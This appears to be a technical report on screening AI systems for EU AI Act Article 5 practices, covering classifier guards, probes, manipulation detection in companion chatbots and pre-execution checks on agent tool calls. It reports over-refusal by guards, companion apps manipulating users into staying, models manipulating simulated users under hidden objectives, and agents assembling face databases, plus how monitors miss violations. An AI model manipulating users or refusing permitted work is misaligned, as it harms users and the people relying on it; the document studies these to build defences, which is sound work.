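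An early prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. The team then greatly expanded the permitted list, varied the training text more and reset the thresholds, which brought false positives down to about 1.74% of traffic under the same rules. A separate pair of classifiers for chemical weapons alone refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The extra refusals were more noticeable among users with innocent questions about chemistry.

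Sharma and colleagues also tested instructing a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as the classifier. They tried it with instructions alone, with written reasoning and with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers caused fewer extra refusals and cost less than any of these, partly because they were built on a smaller model.

An Article 5 guard's permitted list would need as much work as its prohibited one. A weak permitted list would most harm users whose lawful work resembles a prohibited practice, such as haulage firms with drowsiness alarms. Even with a good list, the error rates might be higher than Anthropic's, because the legality of ranking voices by stress depends on whose voices they are, while instructions for making a weapon are usually recognisable from the text and dangerous whoever receives them.

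### Stopping an answer partway

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most chat products display each token as it arrives. An output screen that waited for the complete answer would either delay the display or act after the user had read everything. Anthropic's output classifier therefore calculates a new score at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as the score passes the threshold.

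To train the classifier to do this, the team applied the label of each full answer to every partial version of it. For an answer of T tokens with label y, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless, training minimises:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the score after t tokens, and L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. Including it with weight λ keeps the model from drifting too far from its original training. As training went on, the team gradually replaced each token's own score with the highest score so far, because a guard can't reverse its decision once it has stopped an answer.

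In a test on 10,000 outputs, the guard cut off 117 answers only after harmful information had already appeared. Stopping an answer partway works well for long technical instructions, where the harm builds up over many paragraphs. It would help less with a ranking of stressed employees, because a first line such as "1. Dana, very tense" already discloses an inferred emotion.

### Requests, outputs and the two together

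An input screen acts earlier than an output screen and has access to the user's stated purpose, which an answer may not repeat. But it can't predict everything the system will write. If the supervisor asks only for a summary of yesterday's calls, the assistant might add that Dana sounded close to tears. An input screen would have no reason to flag the request, but an output screen could detect the remark.

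An output screen, by contrast, can miss a prohibited practice that is only visible in the request. If the assistant answers the original request with "1. Dana, 2. Tom, 3. Priya", the list could be a holiday rota, and only the request shows that it ranks people by stress. An input screen may also flag requests that would not have produced a prohibited output, for example because the model would have declined to answer.

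Input screens generally have to process more text than output screens. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average output about 600, because inputs can include long documents and earlier conversation. A prohibited request may be only one sentence of the input.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate screens with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request, then checks the answer alongside the request as the answer appears. The request would show that the three names are a ranking by stress. The change increased the guard's computation by 50%. People whom Anthropic recruited to defeat the guards found serious failures less than half as often per attempt, although no screening method can stop every determined user.

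### A cheap stage before a costly one

Most requests to a call-centre assistant have nothing to do with anyone's emotions, so running all of them through the best available guard would be wasteful. In two-stage screening, a check that uses little compute examines everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate check that uses more. A flag at the first stage leads to further checking instead of a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms. It must rarely miss a real case, though, because a missed case never reaches the second stage.

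*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces screening in stages to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation discarded the great majority of negative examples. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, then uses Safety Reasoner to check that content against detailed rules.

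Anthropic's first two-stage guard used a small language model for the first stage and sent about 10% of traffic to a model three times the size. Together with other improvements, this cut the compute used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process all the traffic.

The team then replaced the small model with a linear probe, which uses calculations that the main model has already made. As a language model writes, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

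p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the activations, W the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the team averaged the totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag by itself. For a model of moderate size, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate guard model needs about 8 billion.

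For one month, from December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the finished system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. It used about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier.

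The 0.05% is not directly comparable with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, because the two figures come from different models, traffic and rules. When the 2026 team measured a guard of the older design, it refused 0.073%. On this evidence, two-stage screening mainly saved money and reduced refusals only modestly. The share of refusals that were mistakes depends on how rare prohibited requests are.

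A call centre that rents its model from another company couldn't use a probe, because it has no access to the activations. It could still screen requests in two stages. A similarity check or a small classifier might pick out requests that involve both staff and recordings, and a policy reader could then examine only those. A word list would be a riskier first stage, because it would miss the question about the night shift, which would then never reach the policy reader.

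### Tests on Article 5

The most relevant published test is from Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write short legal scenarios from the clauses of the AI Act, with one prohibited and one permitted case for each clause. Then they asked various models to tell them apart. Guessing would be right about half the time. On the chapter that contains Article 5, these were the results:

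| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four existing guard models | 49.6% to 56.8% |
| Six general-purpose models | 51.2% to 53.6% |
| Two models that the researchers trained on similar cases | 54.4% and 59.2% |

Every score for this chapter is a multiple of 0.8%, which suggests that it had about 125 test cases. With so few, a model that guessed at random would often score anywhere between 41% and 59%. None of the existing guards did clearly better than that.

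Flaws in the test may partly explain the poor results. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 52.8% on cases that it had written. Either it is very bad at applying Article 5, or many of the scenarios lack the facts needed to decide them, or the labels are unreliable. Three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 scenarios and rated them highly for realism and agreement with the law, but Hu and colleagues do not report asking them to classify the cases without knowing the labels. The scenarios are also stories about disputes, with parties and arguments, and are very unlike a supervisor's one-line message.

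*Poly-Guard* (2025) also includes a test of guard models on requests and conversations based on the AI Act. Both tests predate the two bans added in 2026 and guards such as Nemotron 3.5. No public test appears to measure current guards on realistic requests that lawyers have labelled under each of the ten bans.

An operator would therefore have to build its own test set. The Commission's guidelines would be a good place to start, because they contain many worked examples of both prohibited and permitted practices. For example, the ban on emotion recognition at work covers a call centre that tracks its employees' anger, but not one that tracks its customers' anger. A guard that can't tell such cases apart isn't ready to screen real requests, even if it scores well on hate speech or weapons.

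## Telling manipulation from persuasion in conversations and interfaces

Whether a message breaches the ban on manipulation depends largely on its effect on the person who reads it. Suppose a woman tells a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, that she is going to bed, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) took this line from an audit of real apps. A guard can easily detect the pleading, but the reply doesn't show whether she stayed up, whether she would have stayed up anyway, or whether it harmed her.

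### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

Besides the supply or use of an AI system, the ban has three conditions:

- **Technique:** the system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- **Distortion:** the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
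- **Harm:** this causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link running from the technique through the distortion to the harm.

A subliminal technique uses stimuli that people don't consciously notice, such as an image flashed for an instant during a video. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that are designed or objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or psychological weakness. A technique can count as manipulative even when the person notices the attempt but can't resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

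To assess distortion, the Commission draws on EU consumer law. An authority would normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but it may consider a specific person if the system tailors its messages to them. It would have to prove only that the technique was capable of changing behaviour, not that it had done so.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. It also matters whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen it and what they did to prevent it. The Commission treats two kinds of companion app differently, though a guard might find much the same affectionate language in both. An app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, is one of its examples of significant harm. An app that imitates human warmth to be more engaging, but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment, falls outside the ban.

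### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and dark patterns

Persuasion offers people reasons, or appeals to their feelings, in a way they can recognise and weigh up. Manipulation works by weakening their ability to do this, usually covertly. It often involves deception, which works through a false belief, but someone can also manipulate a person by exploiting their guilt without saying anything untrue. In consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

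A dark pattern is an interface built to steer users against their interests, such as one that lets people subscribe with one click but makes them call to cancel. The term describes the design rather than how it influences people, so it covers interfaces that deceive, manipulate, or just wear people down.

Whether a technique is manipulative can depend on what the user knows. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. The system is not manipulative if it operates openly and users freely consent. Without that consent, the same stimuli could be manipulative, and a guard that examined only the audio would find no difference.

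A countdown timer on a shopping page gives customers accurate information if the price really does rise when it reaches zero, although it may hurry them. If the timer restarts whenever someone reloads the page, it is deceptive and a dark pattern, but Article 5(1)(a) still probably doesn't cover it. A timer that runs on a fixed script is unlikely to be an AI system, and buying a jacket a day early isn't significant harm. Consumer law may well forbid it, though. The answer under Article 5(1)(a) could change if an AI system decided who saw the timer and placed it beside a high-interest loan. If the system picked customers because they were already deep in debt, Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities, might apply instead.

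A sales assistant that flatters customers is usually closer to persuasion. Most customers know that shops pay compliments, and the Act's recitals state that ordinary advertising is not in itself manipulative. However, the Commission does classify a system as manipulative if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. An assistant that tells every customer the coat suits them is therefore different from one that waits until a customer sounds low, even though their transcripts could be identical. In either case, the harm would depend on what the customer bought.

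**The companion app** most plausibly uses a prohibited technique. Its plea exploits the user's sympathy just as she announces her decision to leave, and it may also deceive her if she believes the app needs her. Distortion is plausible too, because she meant to leave. Losing ten minutes' sleep once is not significant harm, but losing it every night for months while withdrawing from other people might be.

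### Labelling dialogue by hand

Developers can use labelled dialogue to train a manipulation detector or to check one built another way. De Freitas and colleagues did the labelling step for companion apps' replies to farewells. They had GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges of messages, and they collected 200 replies per app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics, which included making the user feel they were leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, and pleading.

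The study found manipulation in 59% of replies to goodbyes from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Its main result, 37.4%, is the average for these five apps. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, responded to goodbyes without manipulation, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with an agreement coefficient between 0.91 and 1 (perfect agreement) for every app. This is partly because each reply was short, the coders knew that the user had just said goodbye, and they had devised the categories themselves. Outside labellers working on ordinary conversation would probably agree less.

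A goodbye is a convenient point for a guard to check because the user has stated an intention to leave. De Freitas and colleagues detected goodbyes in older chat logs with a list of 60 expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". Goodbyes appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than 50% of very long ones. A guard could use a similar list as a first filter that needs little compute, then examine only the replies to goodbyes more closely. It would miss users who leave without saying goodbye, but it would cover many of the most engaged users.

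### Models as graders

A model can also grade dialogue, much as a policy-reading guard does, with definitions of the tactics in place of a policy.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used this method on single answers. It has 660 prompts meant to draw out six patterns: favouring the developer's own brand, cultivating friendship to retain users, sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning while rewriting it. Fourteen models answered every prompt, and three graders judged each of the 9,240 answers. A pattern appeared in 48% of the answers on average, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

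That 48% depends heavily on the grader. It matches the grades from GPT-4o, the strictest of the three, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32% for the same answers. The Gemini grader may also have favoured its own family, since it rated those models' answers as less biased towards their brand than the other graders did. The prompts also made dark patterns more likely. In one, a lonely user asks the chatbot to talk every day, so a warm acceptance can count as a retention tactic. The results therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users meet dark patterns, and none of the models tested is more recent than 2024.

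Grading a whole conversation gives the grader more evidence. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. GPT-4o played a user whose profile included psychological weaknesses, and the model under test received a private instruction about its main objective. Each conversation lasted four turns, and another version of GPT-4o then scored it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Fourteen trained annotators also rated 1,680 conversations, two to each conversation.

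The results suggest that guards should not simply count tactics. Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user resisted, from 0 to 1. Resistance was about 0.13 lower for each extra point for faked authority, 0.11 lower for fabrication, and only 0.03 lower for one common form of sycophancy. A guard that added up the scores would give too much weight to flattery and too little to a rare invented fact. However, these are correlations among averages, and the simulated user, GPT-4o, may give in where a person would not. The grader could also read the tested model's private reasoning, which an outside auditor often can't.

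In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), human participants talked to chatbots that in some conditions pursued a hidden incentive. Participants' beliefs moved by 15.8 percentage points on average, including those in the control conditions. A model grader's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57, where 1 would be perfect. The significance level implies that this comparison used only about 18 rated items.

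Human raters and the model both distinguished the manipulative conditions from the controls, but they used the scale very differently. For pursuit of a hidden incentive, human ratings averaged 4.54 out of 5 in the manipulative conditions and 1.42 in the controls. The model's averages were 2.17 and 1.17. An operator who set a guard's threshold at 3 based on the human ratings would miss much of the manipulation if the model then did the grading.

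### How far labellers agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every case gets the same label. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

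In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, a human coder and a model grader each judged whether hedging was present in 19 cases. The human found it in 18 and the model in 14, and they agreed on 15, or 79%. But two raters who answered "yes" that often would agree on about 71% of cases by chance, so kappa is (0.789 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or about 0.27. For another feature, questions, they agreed on 89.5% of cases, but kappa was exactly 0 because the human had answered "yes" every time. With so few negative cases, the test gave little evidence of whether the model could recognise when a feature was absent.

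| Study | Raters | What they labelled | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Two humans | Tactics in replies to a goodbye | Not comparable | 0.91 to 1 |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Two humans | Information manipulation in conversations | 83% | 0.78 |
| Kran and colleagues | Humans and model graders | Harmful content | 95% to 99% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
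| Kran and colleagues | Humans and model graders | Brand bias | 79% to 88% | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Kran and colleagues | Humans and model graders | Sycophancy | 89% to 95% | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | One human and a model grader | Hedging | 79% | 0.27 |

*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) is a test set for the ways people mislead others in conversation, including by omission. Its two human raters independently labelled 100 samples and agreed well, but they had the full evidence packet for each case. A guard may have only part of the conversation.

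Raters agree most on harmful content, which is mostly recognisable from the words. They agree much less on sycophancy and brand bias, where they have to decide whether praise is deserved or a recommendation is fair. The disagreement would carry over to a guard trained on such labels. Even if the raters agreed perfectly, their labels would cover only the technique, since none of them was deciding whether someone had suffered significant harm.

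Studies also classify similar behaviour differently, so their rates aren't comparable. De Freitas and colleagues class the companion's plea as "emotional neglect", while in DarkBench it would probably fall under user retention. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a taxonomy of harmful behaviour that the Commission cites, puts similar clinginess under "domination and control" and reserves "manipulation" for subtler influence, such as inducing guilt through jealousy.

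### Screenshots and page structure

Many dark patterns are in the application surrounding a conversation rather than in the conversation itself. Kran and colleagues list several that their test leaves out for this reason, including fake urgency, preselected options, hidden costs and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

A detector for manipulative interface designs opens the page in an automated browser. It can read the page's code to find boxes that are ticked by default, and use a screenshot to compare the size and contrast of the "accept" and "decline" buttons. It can also reload the page to check whether a countdown restarts, or go through the cancellation process and count the steps. Each check tests one design feature, so the results are easier to verify than a judgement about tone.

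Dark patterns are weak evidence of a prohibited practice because they are too common to help much in picking out the few apps that might breach Article 5. Kran and colleagues cite a 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues that found thousands of dark patterns across 11,000 shopping websites, and work by Di Geronimo and colleagues that found at least one in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps.

### Comparing users and versions

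None of the methods so far shows whether a tactic changes what people do. That requires comparing people exposed to the tactic with similar people who weren't.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The bot replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

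| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Claims to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

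The promise of one more thing was the mildest of the five lines and the most effective. The plea had the smallest effect, though a detector would flag it far more readily. A guard that scored replies by their emotional language would rank them in nearly the reverse order of their effectiveness.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promised remark, and anger led people to write more in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. This is fairly good evidence that the lines kept people in the conversation against their stated wishes. But the participants had said goodbye because they were instructed to, and the longest average delay was under two minutes. The experiment therefore supports the conditions of technique and,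 to some extent, distortion, but provides no evidence of significant harm.

A provider could make a similar comparison by giving two versions of its app to similar groups and measuring how long people stay after saying goodbye. An auditor without access to the provider's data could create test accounts for different kinds of user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) did this with Replika, using a separate account for each simulated persona and putting some scenarios to all of them. If an app sent more pleas to stay to lonely personas than to others, the difference would suggest that it was exploiting loneliness, which no single conversation could show. In the Commission's view, ban (b) does not cover loneliness as a vulnerability, but exploiting it may still breach ban (a).

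### Patterns over many turns

A friend might ordinarily say, "You're leaving already?" In the audit, PolyBuzz used tactics like this in 59% of its farewells. At that rate, a user who said goodbye every night would encounter about 18 in a month. A guard that scored each reply separately might pass all 18 because none was serious enough to block. The evidence of manipulation would be how often the app repeated these tactics and whether it pressed harder after the user said no.

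Detectors can also make the opposite error. Almost any detector would flag the line about grabbing someone's arm, but it may be part of a story that the user asked for and is enjoying. That would be clear only from the earlier conversation.

Sometimes only the outcome distinguishes a harmful case from a harmless one. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise. Any one of its messages could pass for ordinary encouragement, but the chatbot would breach the ban if it pushed some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, those users could reasonably be expected to follow the advice, and a heart attack or similar harm was likely.

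A guard can keep running totals for each user, such as how often the app has tried to keep them talking after they said goodbye, how long they then stayed, and how much time or money they now spend. Rising totals are a reason for a person to review the case, but they don't prove that the app caused the change. Someone may use a companion app more after a bereavement, for example, and the Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the provider could not have foreseen. Keeping the totals also means monitoring private conversations for weeks, which has serious drawbacks.

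### Whether software can act "purposefully"

Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) object that "deploys" and "purposefully" describe a strategic actor, while an AI system generates its outputs by a statistical process. They argue that this wording leads enforcers to ask what the system intended. They would prefer enforcers to ask which outputs a particular configuration produced and who configured it.

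The ban covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so nobody has to prove an intention to distort it. But the word "purposefully" applies to the manipulative technique itself, and the "or the effect" wording doesn't remove that condition. A company could accept that its app had kept people online against their will and still argue that the app had not used a purposefully manipulative technique.

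The Commission's interpretation closes most of this gap. It counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if the technique objectively aims to influence people in the relevant way, even if no human intended it. For example, a system might learn to plead from its training data, or because users rewarded replies that kept them talking. The Commission also treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply, so a false "I need you" might count as deceptive even if it is not purposeful. A court could still take "purposefully" more literally. But if the Commission is right, its test is already close to the one Lasser-Chere and colleagues want.

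The Commission makes one exception for systems whose manipulation is "merely incidental". Where significant harm is reasonably likely, the exception applies only if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent or reduce that harm. A guard that detects and replaces pleading replies could be one of those steps. But its logs could also be used against the provider, because a company that had recorded thousands of pleas and left the app unchanged would struggle to call them incidental.

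## Checking planned actions for surveillance before they run

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little human supervision. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, so Article 5 covers them.

Suppose an events company in Antwerp gives its agent this task: "Collect the photos from every public club and festival page in the city and let people search them by face, so guests can find pictures of themselves." The agent breaks the task into five kinds of tool call:

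| Step | What the agent proposes | A lawful use of the same step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crawl public web pages | A search engine indexes the web |
| 2 | Download the photographs | A library archives news sites |
| 3 | Detect the faces in them | A street-mapping service blurs passers-by |
| 4 | Compute a face template for each face | A phone groups its owner's pictures by person |
| 5 | Store the templates in a searchable index | A film studio finds every scene with a given actor |

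A face template is a list of numbers computed from a face so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Anyone with a photograph of a stranger could compute the face's template, search the index and find out which clubs the stranger goes to.

The five steps together probably breach Article 5(1)(e), the ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping. The scraping is untargeted because the agent takes every face it finds instead of looking for particular people. The company's friendly purpose is no defence, since the ban applies whether or not anyone is harmed.

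An input screen might flag this request, but not "build the photo finder described in spec.md", which could set off the same five steps.

### Between the proposal and the call

In a planned-action check, the program that runs the agent's tools sends the guard the proposed tool's name and inputs, then waits for a decision before making the call.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adds such a check to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, by intercepting the function that moves an agent from one step to the next. It can intervene before an action, after the action returns a result, or when the agent finishes its task.

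Engineers can also put the check in a wrapper around each tool, or in a gateway that all calls pass through. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats the location as an engineering choice, as long as no call can run without passing the check. If the agent has to call the guard itself, it may fail to do so. A guard that only receives logs afterwards can raise an alarm, but by then the Antwerp index would already exist. Such a guard may still be the only option for a company that rents an agent from a supplier who provides logs but no way to intercept calls.

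The same rule can check actions before they run or review them afterward. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a rule checker that took less than a millisecond per check and made identical decisions on 2,975 tool calls whether it examined finished runs or simulated a live check before each call. An operator can therefore test a new rule on last month's logs before using it to block actions, although old logs can't show what the agent would have done after a block.

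AgentSpec has four responses to a violation: stop the agent, ask the user, run another action chosen in advance, or have the model reconsider its plan. Asking the user makes sense when an agent is about to email the wrong person. It would help little in Antwerp, where the user asked for the database and would presumably approve it. A guard for prohibited practices should send the case to someone else, such as a compliance officer.

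### A rule on one action

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a list of conditions to check, and a response. One rule might trigger whenever an agent proposes to compute face templates, check no further conditions, and hold the call for review. It would stop the events company at step 4, but it would also hold the call when a phone computes face templates to sort its owner's holiday pictures.

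Adding the condition "the images came from the web" would fix this only if the guard could check it, and the proposed call may contain only a folder name, such as "batch_07". Moving the trigger to another step doesn't help much. A rule on crawling would hold every search engine's crawls, and a rule on indexing would require the guard to classify a call that contains only lists of numbers, which could represent faces, products or paragraphs of text.

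Single-action rules work better when one action contains the whole violation. One of Wang and colleagues' rules holds a program if its source code both requests a web address outside an approved list and outputs what it receives. In their tests, the rule flagged all 26 programs that an agent wrote to crawl risky websites. The Antwerp agent, by contrast, spreads its work over five kinds of call, possibly hours apart.

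### A rule on the sequence

A sequence rule examines the proposed call together with the steps that led to it. For face scraping, it might look like this:

```
before each proposed call c:
    if   c would store face templates T in a searchable index
    and  an earlier step computed T from images M
    and  M came from public web pages or CCTV
    and  no approved list of specific people covers M
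    then hold c and send the steps so far to a reviewer
```

The letters T and M limit the rule to steps that concern the same data. Without them, the rule would flag a film studio's agent that downloaded web photographs for a newsletter and, in the same run, indexed the faces of the studio's own actors. Such details also mattered in *VIGIL*, where Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own system of sequence rules. When they removed the system's access to the inputs of each call, such as file paths and target objects, the share of violations it caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

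The guard can test the condition about an approved list only if the log is complete, because the condition depends on an approval being absent. If the compliance officer approved a list of missing persons by email, outside the log, the rule would hold a lawful search for them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem on a larger scale in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval or confirmation for a kind of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending files out. Then they replayed recorded runs from existing security tests, in which attackers try to misuse an agent.

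The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in one collection and 71.8% in another, but they also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. They flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs among the banking tasks. The recordings of these runs contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved, and the rules did no better than a list of suspicious verbs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this imprecise are suitable for choosing cases for human review but not for blocking actions. A face-scraping rule would do just as badly if the log didn't record who had approved a list of people.

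Choosing when to stop the run is also difficult. The rule above waits until step 5, and by then the agent has computed templates for thousands of people without their knowledge. Holding the run at step 4 would protect them, but the agent might only be about to remove duplicate pictures and delete the templates. In the attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed from the first collection, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. A cautious operator could require the list of people at step 4 and keep the rule at step 5 as a second check.

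An approved list also needs a limit on its growth. Otherwise the agent could process a new list every day and gradually build a database that the European Commission would still treat as untargeted.

### A model that judges the plan

An operator can give a model the policy, the original request, the steps so far and the proposed call, and ask it whether the agent is heading towards a violation. Unlike writing rules, this does not require the operator to predict tool names. The model could recognise "vectorise portraits" as computing face templates, and could consider the company's stated aim of letting people search by face.

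If the agent writes out a plan at the start, the judge can also intervene before the first photograph arrives. But the agent may not follow an approved plan. Agents usually choose each step after getting the result of the last one, and the same agent can take different steps on different runs of the same task. An agent whose plan to "organise event photos" includes no face templates might start creating them when it discovers that most of the pictures have no captions.

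A model's verdict can also vary between runs, which makes it hard to audit. Kaptein and colleagues want every policy to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same facts gets the same decision. They would still allow a model to make judgments, but as another recorded step in the run. A fixed rule could then hold the index call whenever the recorded verdict was "probably untargeted".

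### The formal model

Kaptein and colleagues describe all these checks with a single function. They treat a run as a path, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), in which each step has a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent. Before each new step, every policy j returns a score:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- **A** is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
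- **P_i** is the path after i steps.
- **s\*** is the proposed step, which has an input but no output yet.
- **Σ** is a record shared by all of the organisation's agents.

The score is the probability that s* would violate policy j. In the Antwerp case, P_i contains the crawl, the downloads, the face detection and the templates, and s* is the call to the index. The sequence rule above is a policy that returns 1 when all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

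Σ matters if the company divides the work. One agent might download the photographs on Monday and another might index the faces on Friday, so that neither path contains the whole sequence. If Σ records that the folder "batch_07" came from a crawl, the policy can still return 1. The guard can keep a short summary, such as where each folder came from and whether anyone has approved a list of people, and update it after each call so that it doesn't have to reread every old step.

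Ordinary access control is a special case of the function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can forbid an agent from computing face templates, but it can't take into account where the images came from. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never build a face database", makes a violation less likely, but it isn't a policy in this sense because it doesn't block the call if the agent proposes it anyway.

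To combine the policies, the model calculates:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_m)

Here m is the number of policies, and v is meant to be the probability that the step violates at least one of them. The guard uses v to decide whether to let the step run, pause it for a person's approval or a change of course, or block it. If ten policies, one for each Article 5 ban, each returned 0.05, v would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues warn that combining many small scores this way might lead a guard to block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

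The formula also gives the right probability only if the policies are independent. If an operator has two versions of the face-scraping policy and both return 0.5 because of the same download, the formula gives 0.75, even though the second version adds no evidence.

In this model, the organisation tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget, B. A budget of 0.1 means that it accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. It is sensible to count useful work, because otherwise a guard that blocked everything would be perfect. But a budget suits company policy better than Article 5, which allows no breaches. Setting B to zero would not solve this, since the guard would then have to block every task with any risk.

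The model is a proposal without experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product is the example implementation. The product's scores are severity ratings, not measured probabilities, because nobody yet has enough reliably labeled runs to calibrate them.

### What rule enforcement achieves in tests

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. For the code agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, and wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of those risks. The agent proposed to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). In two categories, however, the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the figure is 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. When the researchers reviewed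 the flagged programs, they judged about one in six harmless and let those run.

The robot results better show how much the rules interfere with permitted work. Without rules, the agent carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous tasks in one category, which covered breaking and dropping things, but with rules it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the rules kept it from completing about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed.

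Checking the conditions added little delay. It took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for robot tasks, while whole runs took 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. If a rule holds an action for review, the delay lasts as long as the review.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules flagged 87.26% of the risky code, but some were too broad. Given a vague requirement about pouring liquids safely, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A model asked to prevent illegal face databases might similarly ban all face templates.

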